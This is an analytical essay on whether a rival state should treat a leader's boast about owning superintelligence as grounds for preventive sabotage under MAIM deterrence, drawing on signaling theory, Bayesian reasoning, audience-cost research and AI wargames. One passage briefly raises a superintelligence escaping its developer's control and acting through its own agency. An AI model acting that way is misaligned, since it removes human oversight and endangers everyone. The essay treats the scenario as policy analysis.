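
Rehman and his colleagues also argue that A has little reason to comply, because it would lose about as much by stopping its program as by having B destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat against recursion in particular could steer A toward less dangerous methods, and that A would have to spend heavily to protect a recursion from attack. Their answer works because the red line is narrow, so A can respect it and still keep most of its AI industry. A red line against declarations would not steer A toward safer methods.

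Sabotage might also fail to stop A for long. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and slowed both programs without halting either. These exercises are a small sample and weak evidence about real states, but they suggest that s could be low. With C at 20 and L at 100, an s of 0.2 raises the threshold to 100 percent, so B should not act even if it is certain A's bid is real.

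A delay may still be worth having. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint. A six-month delay might be enough for B to negotiate inspections, but would be of little use if A simply rebuilt.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia and likely to misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that talks, inspections and gradual escalation would reduce it. They are right that frightened states might attack each other even without a doctrine that calls for it. But their defense is much less persuasive when a declaration is enough to trigger the threat. Leaders boast far more often than anyone starts an intelligence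 recursion, and every boast could set off a crisis that the race alone would not have caused.

### Where would the line run?

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI doubts that recursion meets these conditions. AI systems speed up AI research by degrees, so a developer can approach full automation in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic known as salami slicing. By the time B was sure a recursion had begun, it might have very little time left. B could demand inspections, but MIRI considers this circular because the threat behind the demand would concern activity B could not see without the inspections.

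Hendrycks and Khoja think B would have enough time, and they deny that deterrence needs a precise line. Courts apply standards such as "reasonable" that nobody has fully defined, and these still affect how people behave. Early, limited sabotage could also show A where B's limits were. Delaney adds that NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive in the air if it knew that nothing would happen. Mueller, in his own chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that an opponent can safely go right up to an explicit line. But ambiguity also has drawbacks. A Russian pilot at least knows which country's airspace he is in, while an AI company may not know which of its experiments a foreign government would regard as the start of a recursion.

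By MIRI's conditions, a declaration has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. B can easily monitor speeches and could publish a list of forbidden claims. But A can build superintelligence without announcing it, so a line drawn at declarations completely fails the first condition. MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier and around something physical, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power.

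### Would a monopoly on AI defeat nuclear weapons?

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect B from a superintelligent A. If so, L is much smaller than MAIM's supporters think. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To take that kind of security away from B, A would need either a first strike that destroyed all of B's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

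Fearon considers both unlikely. A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. B could make this harder by adding decoys and further isolating its command systems from outside networks. If A built an excellent missile defense, B could deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling small ones into A's cities in advance. Fearon notes that Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

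Wildeford and Delaney also question whether superintelligence would bring domination. They suggest that no country may get far enough ahead, that China could steal the leading models, and that states could protect their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument does not depend on any particular weapon, so they can answer that a state producing breakthroughs much faster than its rivals would eventually get past such defenses. Fearon's list of countermeasures cannot rule that out, because nobody knows what a superintelligence would invent. But the list does put the burden of proof on those who want to act early, since B could respond to many of A's advances by improving its own forces rather than attacking.

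Fearon's argument doesn't cover AI systems that threaten security through their own agency, on which he says he has no considered view. That threat is the other half of the case for MAIM. If A loses control of a superintelligence, B's submarines may not protect B. But this danger doesn't depend on A's ambitions. A government that sincerely promised to share superintelligence with the world could lose control of it just as easily as one that promised to rule, so this part of the case gives B no reason to single out states that declare a bid for supremacy.

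The other limit is that even if Fearon is right about what B should fear, B's leaders might disagree with him and act differently than he predicts. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race.

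### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same finding.

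The newsletter Import AI lists four main variables in their framework, and they fit the decision rule fairly well. The expected shift in the balance of power corresponds to L, the effectiveness of preventive strategies to s, and their cost to C. The last variable, how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, overlaps with p and is the one a declaration is most likely to change. A declaration could matter a great deal to B if the other three variables already favored an attack, but if an attack would be costly and unlikely to work, even a very alarming speech should not be enough to trigger one.

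The finding about monopolies makes the case for a trigger harder to assess. It suggests that B is unlikely to attack A over a declared bid, so a threat to do so may not be credible. But it also suggests that B would have more to fear from A after A had won, which is a reason to want A stopped before then.

Delaney is less confident that states would hold back. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI development by at least six months. If it attacked, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and he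 treats the steps as largely independent even though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

Mazarr thinks the conditions for such an attack are missing. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would force a government to choose between war and defeat. According to most of the reports he has seen on official Chinese perceptions, experts there also view the competition as gradual. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, Beijing would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) later proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI whatever course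 it takes, a strategy they distinguish from both winning the race and restricting it.

Leaders' beliefs could change these estimates. According to a passage from the revised paper quoted in Import AI, preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. The newsletter warns that AI policy experts may therefore make an attack more likely by convincing governments that the technology is powerful. Political leaders can have the same effect. When a president says that whoever wins AI wins everything, a rival may conclude that it must not lose, even if it doubts that he has a plan to dominate anyone.

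## When does a leader's statement reveal what a state intends?

After A's president promised to "own" superintelligence, B's analysts had to decide how far to raise their estimate of the chance that A was running a monopoly project, meaning a serious effort to gain a strategic monopoly through AI. The size of the increase should depend mainly on how likely a president without such a project would have been to say the same thing.

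### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the basic theory. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows that the sender can lie freely.

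If both sides want the same outcome, the sender of a message has no reason to lie and the receiver can believe everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver learns nothing useful, an outcome that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call "babbling." Crawford and Sobel found that when the two sides' interests partly align, the sender tells the truth but only vaguely, by naming a range that contains the true value. Messages can be more informative when those interests are closer.

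Suppose only A knows how advanced its AI program is, on a scale from 0 to 100. B thinks every value equally likely and will act on its best guess. A would like B to think the program is 10 points more advanced than it is, perhaps to get better terms in a trade deal, but no more than 10, because a bigger exaggeration might provoke sabotage. B can't believe exact figures, since A would always add 10. But it can believe A when A says only "below 30" or "above 30." B then guesses the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. If the true value is 20, A wants B to guess 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so A truthfully says "below 30." If the true value is 35, A wants B to guess 45, which is closer to 65, so A truthfully says "above 30." If A wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, B couldn't believe even a message this crude and would learn nothing.

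In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2010) points out that an airline can partly believe an applicant who claims to have flying experience, because an inexperienced applicant who lied might end up crashing a plane. If the well-paid job were at a desk and nobody could check the claim, every applicant would say they had experience.

A president speaking at a rally wants applause whether or not the state has a project to monopolize AI. If the president would make the same boast in either case, a rival state can't tell from the boast whether such a project exists.

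In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, pure cheap talk is only one end of a continuum, with statements the listener can verify at the other. Claims about AI are spread along that continuum. If a company says its model can find software flaws, its customers can soon tell whether that is true, but nobody can check what a president means to do with superintelligence in five years.

### How far one boast should move an estimate

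Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives B's analysts an exact answer if they can supply three numbers. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a state like A has a monopoly project, that states with such projects boast 90 percent of the time, and that 80 percent of the other states boast too. Then the chance that a boasting state has a project is

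(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.09 / 0.81, or about 11 percent.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states, 100 have monopoly projects, and 90 of those boast. Of the 900 without projects, 720 boast. B therefore hears 810 boasts, only 90 of them from states with projects. The speech has raised B's estimate of the chance that the speaker's state has a project from 10% to about 11%.

If only 10 percent of the states without projects boast, B hears 90 boasts from them and 90 from states with projects. A boast then raises B's estimate of the chance that a state has a project from 10 percent to 50 percent.

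A acted the same way in both calculations, and its president could have used the same words. States with monopoly projects also boasted equally often in both. The boast became strong evidence in the second only because few states without such projects still made it. For a boast to meet the 40 percent threshold in the earlier example of B's decision rule, no more than 15 percent of those other states could make it.

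B's analysts could also go wrong by treating repeated boasts as independent evidence. With the 80 percent figure, each boast multiplies the odds of a project by only 1.125, but 20 independent boasts would multiply them by more than 10 and raise the estimate to 54 percent. A leader who enjoys saying something once will probably say it again, so 20 boasts by one president may be little more evidence than one.

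Nobody has measured how often states without monopoly projects boast about AI. Judging by declarations since 2017, the rate for promises to "lead" or "dominate" is probably closer to 80 percent than to 10. But few governments without a monopoly project would have reason to promise to stop every other country from building superintelligence, so B should consider exactly what a leader claims as well as how boastful it sounds.

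### Putting a price on words

A costly signal is one that would cost an insincere sender too much to imitate. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that will lose them political support at home if they break it. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, on mobilizing troops for example, that they can't recover whatever happens next.

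An audience cost is the political penalty a leader faces for breaking a public commitment. In his review *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, Trager (2016) explains that audience costs can make a threat believable because voters may punish a leader who backs down, so only a fairly determined leader will threaten in public. Scholars disagree about how much audience costs matter in real crises.

The argument works less well for a boast than for a threat. If a president threatens war over an invasion and the invasion comes, everyone can see whether he goes to war. A promise to "own" superintelligence has no deadline and no agreed test of success. Under Trump's new terminology, an American president could point to almost any successful AI product and claim to have kept the promise. A president who promised to have a government superintelligence laboratory running by a certain date would take a bigger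 political risk.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's. Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not the sender keeps its word. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one NATO base at about $260 million a year. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover some of them by following through. Bomb shelters are an example, since they are expensive in peacetime but save lives if the state goes to war.

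In Quek's experiments, the first three kinds of signal were more credible than a costless signal only when their costs were high. Only reducible costs added credibility even when they were low. A low cost alone is therefore not enough to make a boast convincing.

### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis had drawn a related distinction in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. As Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, a profile of the political scientist, summarizes it, signals are statements or acts that an actor can produce "on the cheap," while indices are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Trager's examples of indices are a state's population and resources. (Jervis's indices are closer to what Fearon calls costly signals than Jervis's own "signals" are.)

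The rally speech is a signal in Jervis's sense. The electricity that A's data centers consume is closer to an index, because A would struggle to fake it and uses it for reasons unrelated to impressing B. An absence can also be an index. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

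Analysts still need a theory to connect an index to intentions. Yarhi-Milo (2013) gives the example of social unrest in a rival state. An analyst who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat unrest as a warning of aggression, while one who doesn't will ignore it. Likewise, B's analysts may agree on how many chips A has bought but disagree about whether A is preparing for an intelligence recursion or just serving a large number of chatbot users.

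### Why a free threat can still be believed

In the fall of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as possible, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had not mobilized troops or promised voters anything. Even so, Trager writes, Russia afterward expected Germany to support Austria.

According to Trager, Germany had taken a risk. Both governments knew that an offended Russia might ally itself with France, Germany's main enemy. Germany would not have run that risk if it had cared little about Austria, so its willingness to do so was evidence that it cared. The message was still what game theorists call costless, because sending it required no sacrifice in itself. Trager compares a signal that costs $100 to send with one that costs nothing to send but leads the receiver to take $100 from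 the sender. Game theorists call only the first costly, although an insincere sender may have just as much reason to avoid the second.

His model lets the threatened state arm, find allies or strike first, instead of only giving way or standing firm. In one simulation, the threatened state initially puts the chance that its opponent would fight at 14 percent. A threat raises that estimate to 49 percent if the opponent had good reason to expect resistance, but only to 26 percent if the opponent expected the state to give way fairly easily, because making the threat was then less dangerous.

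Silence can also be misleading. Where resistance is likely, the absence of a threat lowers the estimate only from 14 to 13 percent, because the most determined states prefer to say nothing and attack an unprepared opponent. Trager finds that some wars happen this way even though the other side would have given in if it had known how serious the danger was. Strong states in his model sometimes imitate weak ones, the reverse of what happens in most earlier models.

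He suggests that public rhetoric can reveal intentions in the same way. When President George W. Bush included Iran in an "axis of evil" in 2002, he risked Iranian retaliation, for instance against American aims in Iraq. His willingness to take that risk may have shown how seriously he wanted to change Iranian policy. Large demands carry a similar risk, and Trager argues in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that a state will not make one unless a smaller compromise would leave it badly dissatisfied.

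Unlike the statements in these examples, the boast about AI by A's president demands nothing of B. Germany wanted Russia to leave Austria alone, so it stood to gain if Russia believed what it said. If A had a monopoly project, announcing it would win no concession and might lose A the element of surprise. B would learn more if A demanded something substantial, such as an end to B's large training runs, knowing that B might retaliate.

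### An admission, or applause?

One argument for believing the boast is that it resembles a statement against interest. American courts allow some secondhand statements as evidence if they were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. By boasting, A's president has invited sabotage, hostile alliances and trade restrictions, which, on this argument, he would not have done unless he meant what he said.

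Skeptics reply that leaders boast because it wins support at home, so B should ignore the boasts. Each side assumes something about how much a boast harms the leader who makes it. Suppose a boast is worth 5 to any president in votes and applause, and another 4 to a president with a monopoly project, because it helps attract money and staff. Which presidents boast then depends on how much the hostile reaction abroad hurts them.

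| Cost of the reaction abroad | President without a project (gains 5) | President with a project (gains 9) | What B learns from a boast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for either | Boasts | Boasts | Nothing |
| 7 for either | Stays silent | Boasts | A has a project |
| 12 for either | Stays silent | Stays silent | No boasts to learn from |
| 3 without a project, 10 with one | Boasts | Stays silent | A has no project |

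People who call the boast an admission assume that B's reaction would inflict a loss of about 7, enough to deter empty boasters but not serious ones. Skeptics assume a loss of 3 or less. Neither side usually considers the bottom row, which may be the most realistic if B would respond with sabotage, because a state with a monopoly project has much more for B to destroy than a state with a slogan and some rented chips. If 50 percent of real monopolists and 80 percent of other states boasted, hearing a boast should lower B's estimate that the state is a real monopolist from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

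The skeptics' assumption fits most recent declarations better. Trump's talk of dominance has obvious uses at home, and Beijing's mild response to "super intelligence" suggests that the phrase has done him little harm abroad. A deterrent threat against such talk would make it riskier and change which leaders boast. But a general rule of ignoring such statements goes too far, because some hurt the leader at home. If a president told voters months before an election to accept higher electricity bills for a government superintelligence laboratory, a rival state could not explain the statement as an attempt to please voters.

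### Aims, plans and resolve

"What a state intends" can mean the outcome it wants (its aim), the steps it has decided to take (its plan), or what it is willing to sacrifice (its resolve). A statement can reveal one of these without revealing the others.

Yarhi-Milo sorts the intentions that states attribute to their adversaries into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo. An opportunistic state would like more power but does not actively seek it, and gives up its ambitions when it expects to lose a lot by pursuing them. Its leaders might sincerely say that they want to own superintelligence. B would be right to believe that they want it, but should not infer that they plan to get it, let alone that they would risk war for it.

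The rally speech is some evidence of A's aim, although a president may also praise an aim he doesn't share. It is weak evidence of a plan, because it names no laboratory, budget or date. It is almost no evidence of resolve, because the president has not had to choose between superintelligence and anything else he values. Germany's message to Russia in 1876, by contrast, conveyed how much Germany cared about Austria's survival but gave little idea of what Germany would do.

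B can learn more about A's plans from an official order, such as Hegseth's January memorandum. But A may abandon even a detailed plan at the first serious obstacle. To judge A's resolve, B would have to see A continue after the project had become expensive or dangerous, for example after a diplomatic crisis or an act of sabotage.

B needs different information for different decisions. If it wants to negotiate, A's aims matter because they affect what A might accept. If it is considering sabotage, it needs to know A's plans to know what to disrupt. Before threatening A, it should have some idea of A's resolve, since a determined state might continue despite the threat.

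### Budgets, chips, laws and people

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. It classes public commitments to test models as tying hands, and spending on testing facilities as a sunk cost. Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centers is an installment cost, and investing in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost. Most of these examples would show that a government or company was behaving responsibly. B needs different examples because it is looking for evidence of a monopoly project.

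| Evidence | Kind of cost | Why A might pay it without a monopoly project |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on AI | Sunk | To support its industry |
| Years of power and upkeep for data centers | Installment | To serve paying customers |
| A law with fixed targets for a state AI program | Tied hands | To create jobs or please voters |
| A secure computing site built for a state project | Reducible, if the project succeeds | To run existing models on military secrets |

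The last column shows why an expensive action doesn't necessarily reveal what a state intends. Suppose that 95 percent of states with monopoly projects build enormous data centers, and that 60 percent of comparable states without such projects build them too. Seeing one would raise B's estimate from 10 percent to only 15. A could spend $50 billion and give B hardly more information than the president's statement did at no cost, because a country that simply wanted a profitable AI industry would have spent the money too.

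**Budgets** are more informative the closer the money is to being spent. A president's request to the legislature commits the state to little. An appropriation is firmer, and money already spent can't be recovered. B should also look at what the money buys. Subsidies for chip factories are consistent with almost any ambition, while a large secret budget for automating AI research would be harder to explain as a commercial investment.

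Spending on **compute**, the chips and data centers that run AI, reveals more about A's intent when the money would be hard to recover. If A's monopoly project fails, A can rent an ordinary data center to businesses and recover much of the cost. A hardened site with no outside customers has fewer other uses, so A gives up more by building it. Building one still would not prove that A seeks a monopoly, since armies want secure computers for many reasons.

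Legislation constrains a government more than an executive order, which the next president can quickly revoke. But a law that only promises "leadership" reveals little about what the government intends. A rival state would learn more from a law that gave the government exclusive control of the most capable models. Companies would fight such a law, and a government that wanted only a thriving industry would have little reason to pass it over their objections.

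Staffing is easy to overlook. If 60 percent of states with monopoly projects moved their best researchers into a secret government laboratory, and only 3 percent of other states did, evidence of such a move would raise B's estimate of the chance of a monopoly project from 10 percent to 69 percent. The researchers might cost far less than a data center, but removing them from companies would damage the commercial industry that an ordinary contender wants to build. B might notice their departure even if the government never mentioned the laboratory, much as Flyorov noticed the missing physics papers.

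CSET warns that officials can misread signals when they lack context. Before treating a company's spending as evidence of its government's plans, B's analysts would need to know who ordered the chips, who can use them and whether the government could take them over.

The same theory implies that A would find it hard to correct a false impression. Patell and Guest argue that a state expecting to become dominant cannot prove its restraint just by spending resources it can't recover. An aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would spend at least as much to look harmless. They regard private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk too, though they think years of consistent statements could be weak evidence. B would learn just as little from a retraction of the rally promise, since A's president would have the same reason to issue one whether or not A had a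 project.

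## How do governments and publics read rivals' statements in practice?

If B's analysts follow the theory, the rally speech should hardly change their estimate of what A is doing. Researchers have used surveys, archives, statistics and games to test whether people read statements that way. Most of them studied threats made during a crisis, which are more specific than a boast about AI, so their results apply only partly to declared ambitions.

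### Do voters punish empty threats?

Audience costs make a public threat believable only if voters punish leaders who back down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested this on more than a thousand American adults, who read about a country invading its neighbor. In one version, the US president said from the start that the United States would stay out. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back, they kept going, and he did nothing. The neighbor got no help in either version, but disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. It rose further if he had also displayed or used force before backing down.

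Tomz assigned the versions at random, so he could be confident that the broken threat caused the difference, but he could not show how much it would matter to a real president. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that he did not compare the penalty for backing down with the political damage from going to war. A president who expects to lose 16 points by backing down and 25 by fighting will still back down, and a rival who knows this has little reason to believe the threat.

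If voters dislike inconsistency in itself, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) describes a survey experiment in which respondents did so, although less severely than for a broken threat. By analogy, a leader who publicly promised restraint in AI might lose some public support for breaking the promise, if voters could tell it had been broken.

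China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they may still care what citizens think. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of selected real events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats that turned out to be empty, which Weiss and Dafoe call bluster.

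A Chinese leader can therefore gain support by sounding tough, as long as he doesn't say exactly what he will do. Most declarations about AI are at least as vague as bluster over an island. If Chinese citizens react to them the same way, Beijing has a reason to make them whether or not it has a plan. But Weiss and Dafoe did not ask about AI, and people under an authoritarian government may be careful about what they say in a survey. Public approval is also weak evidence of whether the officials who could remove a leader would punish him.

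### Do these penalties matter in real crises?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same penalties in crises since 1945 and found "hardly any." They searched for threats by democracies against authoritarian states, then studied in detail the cases that looked most favorable to the theory, including the Suez crisis of 1956, the Sino-Indian War and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Iran hostage crisis of 1979–81. The best evidence for the theory would have been a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to use force, and they found no clear case of this.

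During the Suez crisis, Britain and France gave Egypt a 12-hour ultimatum to let their troops occupy positions along the canal. Egypt refused, and the two countries attacked but withdrew within weeks under American financial pressure. In a British poll that September, before the ultimatum, 49 percent opposed giving Egypt one and 34 percent approved. After the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis. Eden resigned in January because of his health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. Most of his critics objected that he had used force at all, or that he had lied about colluding with Israel.

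The hostage crisis in Iran hurt President Carter politically, but Snyder and Borghard argue that empty threats were not the reason. By January 1980, 58 percent of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action, and he did not threaten military action to free the hostages until April. The public would probably have punished him for a weak policy even if he had never made the threat.

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, seems to have paid more attention to British politics than to the wording of the ultimatum. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, Nasser dropped his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war after seeing film of a large antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square. Snyder and Borghard found no evidence that he considered whether voters would punish Eden for backing down. They expect such reasoning to be rare, because people tend to see a foreign government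 as more unified than it is and to attribute its actions to its character rather than to domestic pressure. B's president may likewise take a line written for A's voters as a sign of A's character.

Historians may find few leaders who were punished for bluffing because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid bluffing. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* gives this as a reason to prefer experiments. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can check what happened to those leaders. As a counterexample, the political scientist Albert Wolf argues that Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert's government fell partly because it failed to deliver on its threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. But Wolf also notes that the American public largely approved when President Obama did not enforce his red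 line over Syria's chemical weapons.

On balance, voters seem to dislike empty threats but to care more about whether the policy is wise. A foreign government therefore shouldn't assume that a president who has promised AI dominance has to keep pursuing it. If voters came to think the project was too expensive or dangerous, they might approve if he dropped it.

### What foreign governments notice

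In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min studied how the White House assessed Soviet resolve during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, which began when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin. Using software trained to classify texts, they analyzed more than 18,000 declassified documents to compare how Soviet public statements, private statements and material actions affected those assessments. Actions had the most influence, followed by private statements and then public statements.

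The White House gave Soviet private messages more weight than speeches, which Katagiri and Min attribute to the noise in public statements. Khrushchev spoke in public constantly, to many audiences, and American officials had to work out which remarks were meant for them. A private message had a known recipient and usually a definite subject. Patell and Guest may still be right that private assurances about AI prove little.

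The study covers only the White House in one crisis, and it relies on records that officials kept and the government later released. It also measures what persuaded American officials, who may have been wrong about Soviet resolve. Still, unlike survey respondents, these officials were deciding whether to risk nuclear war.

Roseanne McManus's *Statements of Resolve* (2017) attributes more influence to public statements. McManus used content analysis to measure how resolved US presidents sounded during military disputes, then compared the scores with the outcomes. Firmer statements were associated with better outcomes for the United States, but mainly when the president looked militarily and politically able to follow through. A president facing strong domestic opposition to the use of force gained much less from sounding firm.

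This is compatible with the Berlin findings if foreign governments read a statement together with what they know about the speaker's means. It also suggests that the rally speech would alarm B more if A had a large lead in AI and a legislature willing to fund a monopoly project. Statistical studies like McManus's can cover many disputes, but they can't easily separate the effect of a statement from the effect of whatever prompted it. For example, presidents may sound firmest when they privately expect to win, so the firm words and the good outcome would have a common cause.

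Evidence from China's state press suggests that rhetoric can also predict action. In 22 of the country's foreign crises and disputes between 1949 and 2020, the more important the *People's Daily* made a dispute sound, the more likely China was to escalate it soon afterward. One explanation is that the government was preparing its citizens for a step it expected to take. But each of these campaigns concerned a particular dispute. A newspaper campaign to convince citizens that a specific island is worth fighting for differs from a president's statement that their country will be first in AI.

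A foreign government also cannot assume that such campaigns are only domestic politics, since a speech that wins votes may also be intended as a warning. Chubb and Wang (2023), in *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs*, consider four reasons why an authoritarian state might publicize a dangerous dispute: to mobilize supporters, threaten foreigners, divert attention or pacify the public. They argue that analysts often treat these explanations as competing when they can be complementary.

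Laboratory experiments suggest that even a costless threat can deter for a while. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had participants play a game for money in which a defender faced a series of possible challengers and could either fight each one or give way. Some defenders could send threats at no cost. These threats deterred challengers in the early rounds, although most bargaining models imply they should have little or no effect. Defenders who had made a threat also became more willing to fight.

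If B's leaders behaved like the defenders in that last result, threatening A over a speech would make them more eager to attack, even if they had learned nothing new about A's data centers. The experiment can isolate this effect because its rules and payoffs were fixed and known. But a cabinet has advisers, allies and weeks of argument to slow it down, and it has far more to lose than a participant's winnings.

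### Leaders and their intelligence agencies

Governments also disagree internally about what a rival intends. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo used archives and interviews to compare how British leaders and intelligence agencies judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how their American counterparts judged the Soviet Union's under Carter and in Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and vivid events, which they interpreted through their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies relied mainly on the adversary's military capabilities.

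Vivid events can change a leader's mind. Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had altered his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else the Soviets had done while he was president. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had been alarmed much earlier by Soviet activity in Africa, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had drawn milder conclusions from the same activity. Reagan, by contrast, came to trust Gorbachev, partly through their summit meetings, while American intelligence agencies continued to stress Soviet weapons programs.

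Yarhi-Milo attributes the difference partly to the work each group does. Intelligence agencies have staff, satellites and long experience devoted to tracking weapons, so they treat weapons as the best guide to intentions. A president meets the other leader in person and may form a strong personal impression. Neither habit is reliable, because personal impressions can be wrong and an agency that watches weapons can be slow to notice that the government controlling them has changed its aims.

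A policy triggered by speech would favor the way leaders read rivals over the way agencies do. A president's televised vow to "own" superintelligence is the kind of vivid cue that leaders remember, while a monthly estimate of A's electricity use is not. If B's agencies reported that nothing at A's data centers had changed, their report would carry no weight under the policy.

Governments would also apply the rule unevenly, because the same words can sound different depending on who is listening. B's president might dismiss the promise as showmanship after a friendly summit with A's president, but take it as a plan if he had felt humiliated there. A could not predict which speeches would bring a response, so the rule would lose the main advantage of using words as a red line, which is predictability.

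The archives contain the reasons leaders and agencies gave for their conclusions, which may not be their real reasons. A president can cite a shocking event to justify a policy he already wanted. Yarhi-Milo's three cases also involve British and American observers, so they are weaker evidence about how Beijing would interpret an American president's boasts.

### Games about AI rivalry

RAND has run exercises closer to the AI case, about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which participants advised the US president. Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted government support.

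The intelligence reports gave far more detail than a boast would, including a budget and a deadline, but the participants still had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timeline and the company's request were true. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

Their views on that advantage influenced their recommendations. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lead favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up their own. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. All of them had read about the same Chinese decision, so the disagreement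 came from their beliefs about AGI. Burdette and Demelash reached a similar conclusion by analysis rather than experiment.

The exercise helps show what advisers argue about and what they find they don't know. But it was run only six times, and the Chinese program appeared in every run, so the results can't show what participants would have advised if they had learned of the same ambition from a speech, or if the program had existed and China's leaders had said nothing.

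*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act for governments and AI companies. The facilitators noticed that races between players were destabilizing, and that all players tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and increased instability. These are the facilitators' observations of many different games, and they don't show how much of the instability came from anything a player said.

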